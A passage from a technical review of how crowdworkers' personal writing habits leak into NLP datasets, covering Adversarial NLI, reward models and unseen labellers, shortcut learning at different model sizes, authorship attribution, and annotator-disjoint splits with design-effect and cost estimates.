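One explanation that has nothing to do with writers is that the exclusive examples come disproportionately from the hardest round. The appendix counts the test examples by round and label but not by type of writer, so it doesn't settle the question. The scores allow an indirect check, however. BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI scores exactly 0 on round 1, because it was the model that the writers had to fool and the test set contains only its mistakes. It scores 28.9 on round 2 and 28.8 on round 3. Its score on any mixture of rounds therefore depends almost entirely on the share from round 1. On the exclusive writers it scored 19.9, which puts that share at

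1 − 19.9 / 28.85 ≈ 31%

Round 1 also makes up 31% of the whole test set. The estimate assumes that the exclusive writers' later examples were about as hard for this model as everyone else's.

Now suppose that all the other exclusive examples came from round 3, which is the least favourable case. After training on all three rounds, BERT scored 57.2 on round 1 and 46.1 on round 3, so its score on this mixture should be

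0.31 × 57.2 + 0.69 × 46.1 ≈ 49.5

BERT's actual score was 46.3. For RoBERTa, the calculation gives 53.5, and the actual score was 49.7. A different mix of rounds could therefore explain about 1 point of BERT's gap and 1.5 points of RoBERTa's, but not the rest. The exclusive examples also could not have come almost entirely from round 3, because RoBERTa would then have scored about 22 on them before it was trained on any new data, and it scored 31.4.

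The remaining explanation is that the models learned something from the regular writers, though it may not be style. When a writer failed to fool the model, the failed hypothesis could still go into the training set. Writers needed an average of 3.4 attempts per verified success in round 1 and 6.4 in the later rounds. A regular writer's successful hypothesis may therefore be in the test set while earlier attempts at the same premise, with the same label, are in the training set. This can't happen with exclusive writers, because none of their work was used for training. Nie and colleagues mention no rule that kept a writer's attempts in the same split, so some of the gap may come from near-copies of test examples in the training set.

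Another of their results makes it more likely that writing habits also contributed. They trained a hypothesis-only version of RoBERTa on all the data, including the new rounds. It scored 46.3 on round 2 and 42.8 on round 3, only 2.6 and 1.6 points below the model that was also given the premise. When trained on SNLI and MNLI alone, the hypothesis-only model scored 29.4 and 32.2, slightly below chance. Most of the full model's gain on these rounds can therefore be achieved with the hypotheses alone. Testing the hypothesis-only model on the exclusive writers would show how much of that gain depends on who wrote the hypotheses, but Nie and colleagues report no such score.

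Adversarial NLI thus gives the 2019 finding moderate support, although the paper interprets its results differently. The margin of error is unknown because the size of the exclusive subset is unknown. The gaps for different models are not independent confirmations, since all the models were tested on the same examples.

### Many writers with a few questions each

The experiment by Malaviya and colleagues points the other way. They write that they replicate the 2019 result, but their own figures don't show it. They compared three ways of choosing 332 to 415 training questions from their dataset, and tested on the rest. The questions came from the one-third of writers with the strongest signs of saving effort, from a random group of writers who did not appear in the test set, or at random from all writers' questions pooled together. They ran this comparison separately for each sign of effort-saving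 and averaged the two random conditions over three runs.

| Sign of saving effort | Effort-saving writers | Random writers | Pooled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little time per question | 84.3% | 87.4% | 87.1% |
| Little text | 85.1% | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| Correct answer typed first | 87.3% | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| Answer from first or last sentence | 84.8% | 88.1% | 88.4% |
| Repeated wording | 86.9% | 86.6% | 87.5% |
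| Copying from the passage | 83.8% | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| All signs combined | 83.4% | 86.9% | 87.5% |

If models relied on recognising writers, accuracy should be lower in the second column of figures than in the third. It is lower in five rows and higher in two, and both columns average 87.5%. The differences are mostly smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.6 to 2.2 points.

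The design left little room for any one annotator to affect the result. Malaviya and colleagues asked each person to write no more than 32 questions, or 2.6% of the total, whereas one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. The model's 87% accuracy after a few hundred examples also suggests that it had learned most of the task elsewhere. The result suggests that the effect is small when no one writes very much, but it does not refute the 2019 finding.

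Training on questions from effort-saving writers lowered accuracy by 3.5 points in the last row and by 2.4 on average. Malaviya and colleagues take this as a sign that models specialise in such writers' questions. But some of the drop may reflect a harder test. When all the effort-savers' questions go into training, only the more careful writers' questions remain for testing, and these more often require the reader to combine several sentences. Using the same test questions for every training set would separate the two effects.

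### Labellers whom a reward model has never seen

Companies that build chatbots also depend on small groups of annotators. In a common method, labellers see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. A reward model then learns to give each response a score, so that the probability that a labeller prefers response a to response b is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

where r is the score. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. If the reward model has learned the tastes of a few dozen people, the chatbot will learn them too.

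*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports a test of how well reward models predict the preferences of unfamiliar labellers. The researchers divided their labellers into five groups and trained five reward models, each on four of the groups, from three random starting points. The models predicted 72.4% (±0.4) of the preferences of labellers in their training data and 69.6% (±0.9) of those of the group left out, compared with 50% for guessing. As in the TVQA experiment, each group was left out in turn, so one unusually difficult group can't produce the gap by itself.

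The 2.8-point drop is in the same direction as the 2019 finding, but its cause is different. The labellers did not write the responses, so a reward model that doesn't receive labeller IDs can only learn the average taste of its training labellers. It predicts their choices slightly better than other people's because the average is theirs. It is unclear whether the 72.4% was measured on new comparisons by the training labellers or on comparisons the models had trained on. If it was the latter, some of the gap would be memorisation.

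In the InstructGPT study, labellers who had produced no training data also compared the finished models. They ranked the models much as the training labellers did, and strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. The 2.8-point drop in the reward model's accuracy did not change the overall ranking.

More recent work starts from the assumption that labellers differ and asks how to adapt to a new one. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, argue that a single score for everyone cannot represent real differences in taste. They train a model to produce several scores for each response instead of one. Each person i has a set of weights w that determines how much each score counts:

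rᵢ(x, y) = Σ wᵢₖ φₖ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and φₖ is the k-th shared score. For a new person, the method keeps the shared scores fixed and learns only the weights, which takes just a few comparisons. Bose and colleagues report separate results for people in the training data and for new people, and say their method adapts better to new people than earlier methods did.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use the same formula but also train the starting point for the weights. In each training step, the model adjusts the weights to a few of one person's comparisons, then tries to predict others by the same person. Training uses the errors in these predictions to improve the starting weights and the shared scores, with extra emphasis on people who are hard to predict. They report that this beats existing methods when there is little data per person.

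*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) compares a personalised reward model with a single shared one on two datasets. With fewer than ten answers per person, the personalised model was 10–15% better at ranking unseen pairs of responses. A separate model for each person did poorly because it could not learn from anyone else's answers.

These results resemble Geva and colleagues' augmentation test, except that here the model is meant to gain from seeing a few of a person's examples. The scores for new people in this work are therefore not comparable to InstructGPT's 69.6%, which came from models that had seen none of the new labellers' comparisons.

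### Repeated authors in text classification

Researchers who classify social media posts face a related problem, since one user may have written several of the posts. Utsa (2026), in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, measured how much this affects a model that distinguishes posts in anxiety forums from posts in general forums. The dataset had 286,994 Reddit posts, half from each type of forum. The model's F1 score was 89.3% (95% confidence interval 89.0% to 89.7%) when the split kept each author's posts together, and 90% when the posts were split randomly.

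The label depends only on the forum, so someone who posts only in an anxiety forum always has the same label, and a model could predict it by recognising the author. Utsa's model had little opportunity to do this. The anxiety posts came from 86,880 people, an average of 1.7 each, so many test posts had no counterpart by the same author in the training data, even under the random split. The model was also a logistic regression with only 13 features, such as the length of the post, the tone of its words and how often it used "I" or "me", which is far too few to store the habits of tens of thousands of people.

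The general posts also lacked consistent user identifiers, although Utsa reports that no author appeared in more than one set. If authors could be matched reliably only in the anxiety half, the stricter split may still have left some authors in both training and test sets, and the measured inflation would be too low. The 0.7-point inflation is in the same direction as the 2019 finding, but it is weak evidence about a dataset in which five people wrote most of the examples and a large neural network learned from them.

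## Whether larger pretrained models rely more on writing style

Modern language models have billions of weights, unlike Utsa's small classifier. A larger model is better at picking up faint patterns in a text, including those that identify its writer. But it also answers more questions by understanding them, which leaves less room for the writer's habits to improve its accuracy.

The earlier example with writers A and B shows how these effects combine. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share s of the questions. For the rest, it relies on the length of the options and a guess at the writer that is right with probability q. It then gets those questions right with probability 0.2 + 0.6q, compared with 0.5 for questions by a new writer who has no length habit. Its advantage on familiar writers is therefore

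(1 − s)(0.6q − 0.3)

The values of s and q in this table are invented.

| Model | Answers it knows (s) | Correct guesses at the writer (q) | Accuracy, familiar writers | Accuracy, new writers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 60% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 5.4 |
| Medium | 30% | 80% | 77.6% | 65.0% | 12.6 |
| Large | 60% | 90% | 89.6% | 80.0% | 9.6 |
| Very large | 95% | 99% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 1.5 |

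As the model gets larger, the difference in accuracy between familiar and new writers grows and then shrinks, although the model gets steadily better at exploiting the writers. The small model makes 1.1 times as many errors on new writers as on familiar ones, and the very large model makes 2.4 times as many. This ratio, 0.5 / (0.8 − 0.6q), does not depend on s, so it measures reliance on the writers regardless of how much the model knows.

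### Why some features win over others

The calculation assumes that the model uses writers' habits only when it can't answer the question without them, but fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this. If the question's meaning and a writer's habits both predict the right answer in training, the model can learn to use either.

According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that two things predict how much a feature influences a fine-tuned model. The first is extractability, meaning how easily a probe can read the feature from the model after pretraining. The second is the evidence available during fine-tuning, such as examples in which an easily extracted feature and the intended one point to different answers. The 2023 paper reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards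 instead of correct answers, also favours features that are easier to extract.

Image models behave similarly. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes experiments from 2020 in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models usually favoured the feature that a linear classifier could more easily read from the untrained model. In some cases they relied on a less predictive feature because its relationship to the label was linear.

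A lexical cue such as "not" has a simple relationship of this kind, since the word is evidence for one label. A personal habit is harder to use because the model may first have to infer the writer, as with A and B. Greater size should therefore help more with personal habits than with lexical cues, which even the word-counting classifiers of 2018 could use.

But larger models can also extract a sentence's meaning more easily. In 2020, Warstadt and colleagues reported that RoBERTa needs far more pretraining text to prefer grammatical features over surface features than to represent grammatical features at all. More pretraining could therefore make a model rely less on style, even if it also makes style easier to detect. The outcome depends on whether meaning or style becomes easier to extract at a faster rate, and only experiments can show that.

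A fine-tuned model may not use every feature that a probe can extract from it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) cites a study that found irrelevant features easier to extract from models trained on balanced data, where those features could not help predict the label. In the paper's own tests with artificial data, one type of feature remained easy to extract even when it was unrelated to the label, while another became harder to extract as its link to the label weakened.

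### What a weak model can miss

Some researchers look for artifacts by training a model too small to learn the task well, assuming it will learn mostly shortcuts. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned TinyBERT (4 million parameters) on MNLI. It labelled 67% of the development examples correctly, compared with 84% for BERT-base (110 million parameters).

They then examined the 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was most confidently wrong. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, nearly all with a negation in the hypothesis, and entailment for 51%, most with at least five words shared between the premise and hypothesis. Negation and word overlap are both well-known artifacts, and the small model had picked them up without any guidance.

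Sanh and colleagues used these mistakes to train a better model. They froze TinyBERT and added its score w for each label to the score m of BERT-base:

e = w + m

They trained BERT-base to make the combined score e correct. When TinyBERT is confidently right, the combined score is already good, so BERT-base learns little from the example. When TinyBERT is confidently wrong, BERT-base has to learn enough to outweigh TinyBERT's score. They used only BERT-base's score at test time.

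They tested the new version on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words but often lack entailment. On the pairs without entailment, it scored 56.4%, compared with 26.7% for ordinary BERT-base. Its accuracy on MNLI fell by three points, to 81.4%. The method did not help on the "hard" MNLI examples, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The new version scored 76.5% on these and the ordinary one 77.0%.

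The method removes only the shortcuts that the small model finds, and personal style may not be among them. TinyBERT might learn a habit that many writers share, or the habit of someone who wrote a quarter of the dataset. It is less likely to recognise dozens of writers and adjust for each. If it doesn't, the method won't reduce BERT-base's reliance on style and may even increase it, since style can help with the examples that TinyBERT gets wrong. Sanh and colleagues did not test for writers' habits, so this is only a possibility.

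A larger helper model might detect style, but it would also learn more of the task, so the method would discourage BERT-base from using legitimate knowledge as well. The researchers found such a trade-off between accuracy on MNLI and accuracy on tests such as HANS.

### Evidence that larger models rely less on artifacts

Parmar and colleagues' study of instruction bias has the most direct comparison of model sizes on crowdsourced artifacts. They tested T5-base (220 million parameters) and T5-large (770 million) on questions that follow the dominant pattern in a dataset's instructions and on questions that don't. When trained only on questions with the pattern, the base model scored on average 24.5% lower on questions without it, and the large model scored 8.3% lower.

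The base average includes DROP, where the score fell by 58%, but the large average doesn't. The model used for DROP wasn't T5 but one with 355 million parameters, designed for numerical questions. The table shows the published base averages and averages recalculated from each dataset's scores.

| Datasets in the average | Model | Drop, trained on pattern questions only | Drop, trained on all questions |
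|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | Base | 24.5% | 7.1% |
| Without DROP | Base | 16.3% | 9.8% |
| Without DROP | Large | 8.3% | 2.6% |
| Without DROP and ROPES | Base | 14.1% | 7.7% |
| Without DROP and ROPES | Large | 10.0% | 5.2% |

Without DROP, the large model's advantage is smaller in the first comparison and larger in the second. Much of the remaining advantage comes from ROPES, a reading comprehension dataset on which the base model did worse on questions without the pattern, while the large model did slightly better on them. On two other datasets, CLARIQ and PIQA, the drop was a little bigger for the large model. The large model's scores on Quoref are identical in the two experiments, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

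The large model was therefore less sensitive to instruction patterns on average, but the difference was less consistent than the published averages imply. The large model was only three and a half times the size of the base model. The result provides little evidence about personal style, because most writers share these patterns.

In Sanh and colleagues' results, TinyBERT scored 66.9% on MNLI's ordinary development examples and 46.7% on the hard ones, a difference of 20 points. For BERT-base, which is 27 times larger, the difference was under 8 points. The relative increase in errors was similar, however. TinyBERT's error rate was 1.6 times as high on the hard examples as on the ordinary ones, and BERT-base's was 1.5 times as high. By this measure, the larger model was mostly better at the task overall and relied only slightly less on hypothesis-only cues.

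On the HANS pairs without entailment, BERT-base scored 26.7%, compared with 0.4% for TinyBERT. This was still below the 50% expected from guessing, so BERT-base still used word overlap as a shortcut.

Much larger models may also resist planted shortcuts better. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with an irrelevant pattern in 10% or 90% of the examples, such as an unneeded date in the correct answers. They evaluated 162 trained models and write that the larger ones may be more robust overall, but call this inconclusive. On one instruction-following task, smaller models sometimes did slightly better.

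Most research on negation in larger models has addressed a different problem. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. One winning entry inserted "not" into OpenBookQA questions, which makes the previously correct option wrong. For example, given the options "dog" and "pigeon", the correct way to complete "A beagle is not a type of" is "pigeon". Small models guessed at random, while most of the larger ones did worse because they answered the original question.

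These models ignored negation, whereas an MNLI model that learns negation as a cue for contradiction gives it too much weight. The result therefore doesn't show whether larger models rely more or less on that cue. The tested models also date from 2023 or earlier, and one series improved again at its largest size.

### Evidence that larger models pick up more patterns

Language models can also learn from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called few-shot or in-context learning, and the model can learn an accidental pattern in the examples as well as the task.

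McKenzie and colleagues describe an entry called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to say whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. In the prompt's ten examples, people always won the good bets and lost the bad ones. In the test question, the outcome went against the odds. For instance, someone with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5 won the bet. Small models scored at chance, and larger ones scored below chance because they had learned to judge a bet by its outcome.

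Some of the largest models reversed the trend. GPT-4 did well on the task, and Google's PaLM models got worse and then better as their size increased. This resembles the table of invented models, in which a shortcut matters most at medium sizes, when a model is large enough to detect it but too small to do the task without it.

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with four examples and added a shortcut, such as the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the examples with one label. They then added the same text to test sentences with a different label. They conclude that larger models are more likely to use the shortcut. The table averages their results for Meta's OPT models over four datasets, three on sentiment and one on offensive language.

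| Parameters | Normal accuracy | Points lost with the added word | Points lost with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 |

With the added word, only the largest model's loss stands out, and with the added sentence, the losses are almost the same at every size. Tang and colleagues also compared two GPT-2 models. The larger lost 34 points of accuracy on average with the added word and the smaller lost only one, but the smaller model's accuracy was already at chance without it. The results therefore support the claim only weakly.

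They also rewrote the examples with one label in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible, and the models used the style as a shortcut. This shows that models can use a style as a cue even when no particular word marks it, although a crowdworker's habits are much less conspicuous than Shakespearean English.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested something closer to ordinary writing style, the order of the parts of speech in a sentence. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on about 21,600 facts from Wikipedia, using a different sentence structure for each subject area, such as places or creative works. They then tested the models on facts in their usual structure, facts in another subject area's structure, and paraphrases with a different structure but the same meaning. Scores run from 0 to 1.

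| Parameters | Usual structure | Structure from another subject | Paraphrase of the usual structure | Paraphrase from another subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

All three models lost roughly half their score when the structure came from the wrong subject area. The larger models did better on paraphrases within a subject area, but the 13-billion-parameter model lost the most when the paraphrase came from a different area. Shaib and colleagues conclude that size does not reduce reliance on sentence structure. In their data, each subject always had the same structure, so the pattern was much stronger than most crowdworkers' habits.

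Models of different sizes can also be compared on how well they predict the way individual people label a text. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the winning entry in a competition on this task. The system puts a person's earlier ratings into the prompt, about 16 to 35 of them on average. Sorensen and Choi also tested Google's Gemma 3 models at four sizes without any extra training. The table shows the errors, so lower is better. The irony and inference columns give the share of wrong predictions, and the other two give the distance from the person's actual rating.

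| Model | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.341 | 0.219 | 0.308 | 0.429 |
| 4 billion | 0.351 | 0.201 | 0.174 | 0.314 |
| 12 billion | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
| 27 billion | 0.312 | 0.176 | 0.120 | 0.246 |
| Always the most common label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

The largest model beat the smallest on every task, but not every increase in size helped. On irony, only the largest model did better than always choosing the most common label, and by very little. The paraphrase and inference tests had only about 200 ratings each, all from four people.

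A larger model may predict a person's ratings better because it understands the texts better, not because it has learned more about the person. Sorensen and Choi showed that the person's ratings matter, since their 12-billion-parameter system made more errors on all four tasks when the prompt contained only one rating. But they tested this at only one model size. Repeating the test at each size would show whether larger models gain more from information about the individual.

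### Author recognition at different sizes

Results are clearer for recognising authors. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* describes a method that requires no training on authorship. One language model rewrites each text in a neutral style. A second model receives the neutral and original versions of one author's text, followed by the neutral version of a disputed text, and calculates the probability of the disputed text's original wording. That probability should be higher if the same person wrote both texts.

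Increasing a Llama model's size from one billion to eight billion parameters raised the share of correctly attributed texts from 44% to 71% on one set of fiction. On two sets of fan fiction, the share rose from 52% to 70% and from 72% to 89%. On corporate emails, it stayed between 21% and 23%, possibly because that dataset contains erroneous messages and other inconsistencies.

In a second test, the model decided whether two texts were by the same person. From a one-billion-parameter model to a 24-billion-parameter one, the F1 score rose by about 11 points on two sets of fan fiction. It rose by only about 6 points, from 62% to 68% and from 63% to 69%, on two sets of Reddit posts chosen so that topic would be of little help. Some of the improvement on fan fiction may therefore come from recognising the subjects an author writes about. The 24-billion model also differs from the smaller ones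 in model family, not only in size.

*Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) found the same trend for excerpts from novels by 27 authors. Accuracy rose with model size, though each added parameter helped less, and the most accurate model was an eight-billion-parameter Llama.

*From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a different conclusion after studying the Federalist Papers, a set of eighteenth-century political essays whose authorship scholars have long disputed. Embeddings from larger models did not necessarily identify the writers better, because the best clues were common function words rather than meaning. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with embeddings. Whether a larger model recognises a writer better therefore also depends on how researchers extract the information.

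### How style can reach a model without fine-tuning

Geva and colleagues' models learned writers' habits by fine-tuning on thousands of examples those writers wrote. Researchers now often test large models zero-shot, giving them the question without any examples. A model tested this way doesn't learn the habits of a dataset's writers through fine-tuning, but those habits can still reach the model in two other ways.

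The prompt may contain examples by the person who wrote the test question. If a researcher picks five examples at random from CommonsenseQA, there is at least a 37% chance that this is true of one or more of them, based on the shares of the dataset's five most productive writers. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, one example in eight was enough to teach a model an obvious planted shortcut. A real writer's habits are less obvious, and Chen and colleagues found them hard to detect in single annotations. Prompts with dozens of examples, like those of Sorensen and Choi, would give a model a better chance to learn them.

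The dataset may also be part of the model's training data. Developers often teach models to follow instructions by training them on collections of older datasets rewritten as instructions. Shaib and colleagues tested models on tasks from one such collection, FlanV2, including a version of SNLI. With words replaced by synonyms, OLMo-2 scored 0.61 when the prompt used the task's own sentence structure and 0.46 when the structure came from another task. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the scores were 0.84 and 0.81. These differences concern the wording of the instructions, not the style of SNLI's writers, but a model that has learned such details of a collection could also have learned the writers' habits.

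A zero-shot model can also benefit from habits that many test writers share, because it may have learned them from other tests. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, trained simple classifiers to predict the answers in 19 benchmarks, mostly from words and pairs of words. The classifiers did much better than chance on several benchmarks. For nine of the 19, including Adversarial NLI, the most useful features in tuning were measures of readability and vocabulary, which are closer to prose style than single words are. On some benchmarks, though, no features worked well.

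Pacchiardi and colleagues also compared how 44 language models did on the questions that the classifiers got right and on those they got wrong. Where the classifiers did well, the models often did better on the questions that the classifiers got right. The researchers take this as a sign that some models may use the same patterns, but don't consider it conclusive. Those questions may have been easier.

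### Measuring reliance on writers at each model size

Geva and colleagues ran their three tests only on BERT-base. No published study appears to have repeated all three on several sizes of the same model, although papers on other subjects may contain such results. The experiment would be practical with OLMo-2 because its developers publish its training data, so researchers could check whether it contains the dataset.

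For the unseen-writer test, researchers could repeat the augmentation test at each model size, with the earlier control that uses other people's questions on the same subjects. For each major writer, they could then divide the model's errors when trained without that writer's examples by its errors when trained with them. The calculation with A and B suggests that this ratio is easier to compare across model sizes than a difference in accuracy.

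A lexical cue, such as negation in MNLI, can serve as a control. Researchers could train one model on the ordinary data and another on a set of equal size in which negations are equally common with all three labels, then test both on the same ordinary examples. The ratio of their errors would measure how much the cue had helped. If the ratio for writers grew with model size while the ratio for negation stayed level or fell, larger models would be relying more on style relative to lexical cues. If both ratios fell, larger models would be relying less on both.

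The other two tests would help explain the result. If larger models recognise writers better, giving them the writer's ID should help them less, even as the error ratio for writers rises. To check that any gain comes from the writer's identity, researchers could also train each model with the IDs shuffled among the examples. Probes of the fine-tuned models would show whether larger ones contain more information about the writers. If they do but the error ratio stays the same, the larger models are not using the extra information.

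The main difficulty is that large models may make too few errors for a reliable comparison. A model that gets 95% of 500 questions right makes 25 errors, and an equally accurate second model could easily make 35 by chance. The test would need records of who wrote each example, and either thousands of questions or a dataset on which large models still make many errors.

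## Collecting and splitting data to limit the writer's influence

Every test described so far needs a record of who wrote each example. Researchers who keep that record can also use it to build a fairer test set by putting all of each person's examples in either the training set or the test set.

### How to build an annotator-disjoint split

1. Store an annotator ID with every example from the start of data collection.
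2. Group the examples by writer.
3. Assign whole groups at random to the training set or the test set until the test set is large enough.
4. As a control, split the same data at random into training and test sets of exactly the same sizes. Train the same model on both splits.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other writers in the test set, ideally until every writer has appeared there once.
6. Report the average difference between the two scores, how much it varies between groupings, and how many writers each test set contains.

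Examples that share a source text, fact or concept need the same care, because content, like style, can leak between the sets. If the annotator-disjoint split keeps each fact on one side, the control must too. Otherwise the difference between the scores reflects overlap in both facts and writers.

Keeping both writers and facts separate between training and test sets discards many examples when many people write about the same fact, as in OpenBookQA. Suppose researchers reserve for testing a fifth of the facts and the writers who produced a fifth of the examples. About 4% of the examples then have both a test writer and a test fact, and 64% have neither. The remaining 32% pair a test writer with a training fact, or the reverse, and go unused.

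If the differences from G groupings have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average is about s/√G. This estimate is slightly too small, because the groupings share most of their training data.

In the TVQA experiment, Yang and colleagues measured an average change of −8.2 points, with a standard deviation of 12.7 across the ten held-out annotators. That gives a standard error of 4.0 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −17 to +1. The change is far larger than chance would produce if the only uncertainty were which questions these ten people wrote. But the interval also covers uncertainty about which ten people took part, which matters for predicting results with other annotators. Much of the spread comes from w118's easy questions, and a separate control for each annotator would cancel out most such differences in difficulty.

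### What a test set by six people can show

StrategyQA is a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer. To say whether Aristotle used a laptop, a system has to work out when he lived and when laptops were invented. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) split the questions by annotator in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*. The 2,290 training questions come from 23 writers, and the 490 test questions come from 6 others.

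This prevents a model from gaining anything by recognising a test writer, but it makes the score depend heavily on who the six people are. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview many people in a few villages, because neighbours tend to resemble one another. They measure the loss of information with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per writer, and the intraclass correlation ρ measures how similar the model's results are on two questions by the same writer. It is 0 if the writer makes no difference, and 1 if the model gets either all or none of each writer's questions right. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would carry the same information.

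StrategyQA has about 82 test questions per writer. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 81 × 0.05, or about 5, so the 490 questions provide about as much information as 97 independent ones.

The value 0.05 is only an illustration, but it is plausible. For a model with 64% accuracy, it means that the standard deviation of accuracy between writers is about 11 points. In the TVQA experiment, the variation between held-out annotators, after subtracting what chance would produce, corresponds to a ρ of about 0.06, or only about 0.01 without w118.

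The table shows what these values would mean for a StrategyQA model that Geva and colleagues gave only the question. The model scored 63.6%, compared with 53.9% for always giving the more common answer.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions | 95% margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 490 | ±4.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 271 | ±5.7 |
| 0.05 | 5.05 | 97 | ±9.6 |
| 0.10 | 9.1 | 54 | ±12.9 |

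With ρ at 0.05, the lower end of the interval is just above 53.9%. The reported standard deviation of 1.3 points is much smaller because it comes from training the model seven times and testing it each time on the same six people's questions.

Collecting more questions from the same writers would help little. No matter how many questions k writers produce, the set is equivalent to at most k/ρ independent questions, which is 120 for six writers. If 49 people had written ten questions each, the same 490 questions would be equivalent to about 338 independent ones. The formula assumes that each writer contributes the same number of questions. If one of the six had written half of the test set and the others had split the rest equally, the design effect would be about 8.

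Comparisons between two models on the same test set are less affected by who wrote the examples, since easy examples raise both scores. But the baseline scores all come from the annotator-disjoint test set, so they can't show how much higher the scores would have been on a random split.

### Limiting how much each person writes

The simplest way to get more information out of a test set is to recruit more writers and cap how much each one contributes. Geva and colleagues did both for StrategyQA and kept recruiting new people throughout the project. The average writer still produced 96 questions, more than OpenBookQA's average of 65, but a cap stops any one person from writing a quarter of the data.

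The most common three-word sequence occurs in about 1% of StrategyQA questions, compared with 9.2% in HotpotQA and 4.8% in ComplexWebQuestions, two similar datasets. This suggests more varied writing, but the cap on questions per writer is only one possible cause. The researchers also prompted writers with a single Wikipedia term instead of a long passage, and used models to reject easy questions. StrategyQA's questions are also shorter, which leaves less room for any given sequence. Malaviya and colleagues, who asked people to write no more than 32 questions each, found that models did not perform consistently worse on questions from new writers, but they had no uncapped group for comparison.

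Hiring more writers costs more because each one needs training. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, paid about $120 to train each writer who qualified for their most carefully supervised group, plus $1.75 per question. If each writer produces m questions, the cost per question is about 1.75 + 120/m dollars. Multiplying this by the design effect gives the cost per effectively independent question. The table assumes that ρ is 0.05.

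| Questions per writer | Cost per question | Design effect | Cost per independent question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $13.75 | 1.45 | $19.94 |
| 36 | $5.08 | 2.75 | $13.98 |
| 82 | $3.21 | 5.05 | $16.23 |
| 500 | $1.99 | 25.95 | $51.64 |

The cheapest choice is about 36 questions per writer, or about 82 if ρ were only 0.01. These figures leave out what the researchers paid people who began the training but didn't qualify. Including those payments would favour somewhat higher caps.

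### Varying the sample questions

Limiting how many examples each writer contributes does not stop writers from copying the same habits from shared instructions. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing writers more varied sample questions and checking for repeated phrases during collection. To vary the samples, researchers could rephrase them with a language model, or keep a growing pool of good examples and show each writer a different random selection.

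They didn't test these ideas. Their small experiment with graduate students only compared giving samples with giving none. Adding more samples may not be enough. In five of the 14 datasets they studied, workers used the dominant pattern more often than the instructions did, and those five had between 7 and 18 samples, compared with an average of about 8.

Giving each annotator different sample questions could also replace shared phrasing habits with individual ones. If one writer sees mostly "how long" questions and another sees mostly "what is the duration" questions, they become easier to identify by their phrasing. Researchers could avoid this by drawing new samples for every question, so that no one copies the same ones for long.

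### Changing the writing task

Other researchers have changed what writers do. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, collected five sets of 8,500 examples in the style of MNLI. One set used the original procedure as a baseline, and each of the others changed one thing:

- a whole paragraph as the premise, instead of a sentence
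- text boxes that already contained a copy of the premise, for the writer to edit
- text boxes that already contained a different but similar sentence
- a second, contrasting premise, with the rule that the new sentence must be true (or false) only of the first one

They then trained RoBERTa on each set, with and without the premises. They also used each set as preliminary training for SuperGLUE, a collection of eight other language tasks. RoBERTa scored 67.3 on SuperGLUE without this preliminary training.

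| Writing task | Hypothesis only | Premise and hypothesis | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9% | 84.8% | 72.2 |
| Paragraph | 48.3% | 78.3% | 70.3 |
| Edit the premise | 40.4% | 82.9% | 69.6 |
| Edit a similar sentence | 45.1% | 82.5% | 70.3 |
| Contrasting premise (two labels) | 56.9% | 91.6% | 69.2 |

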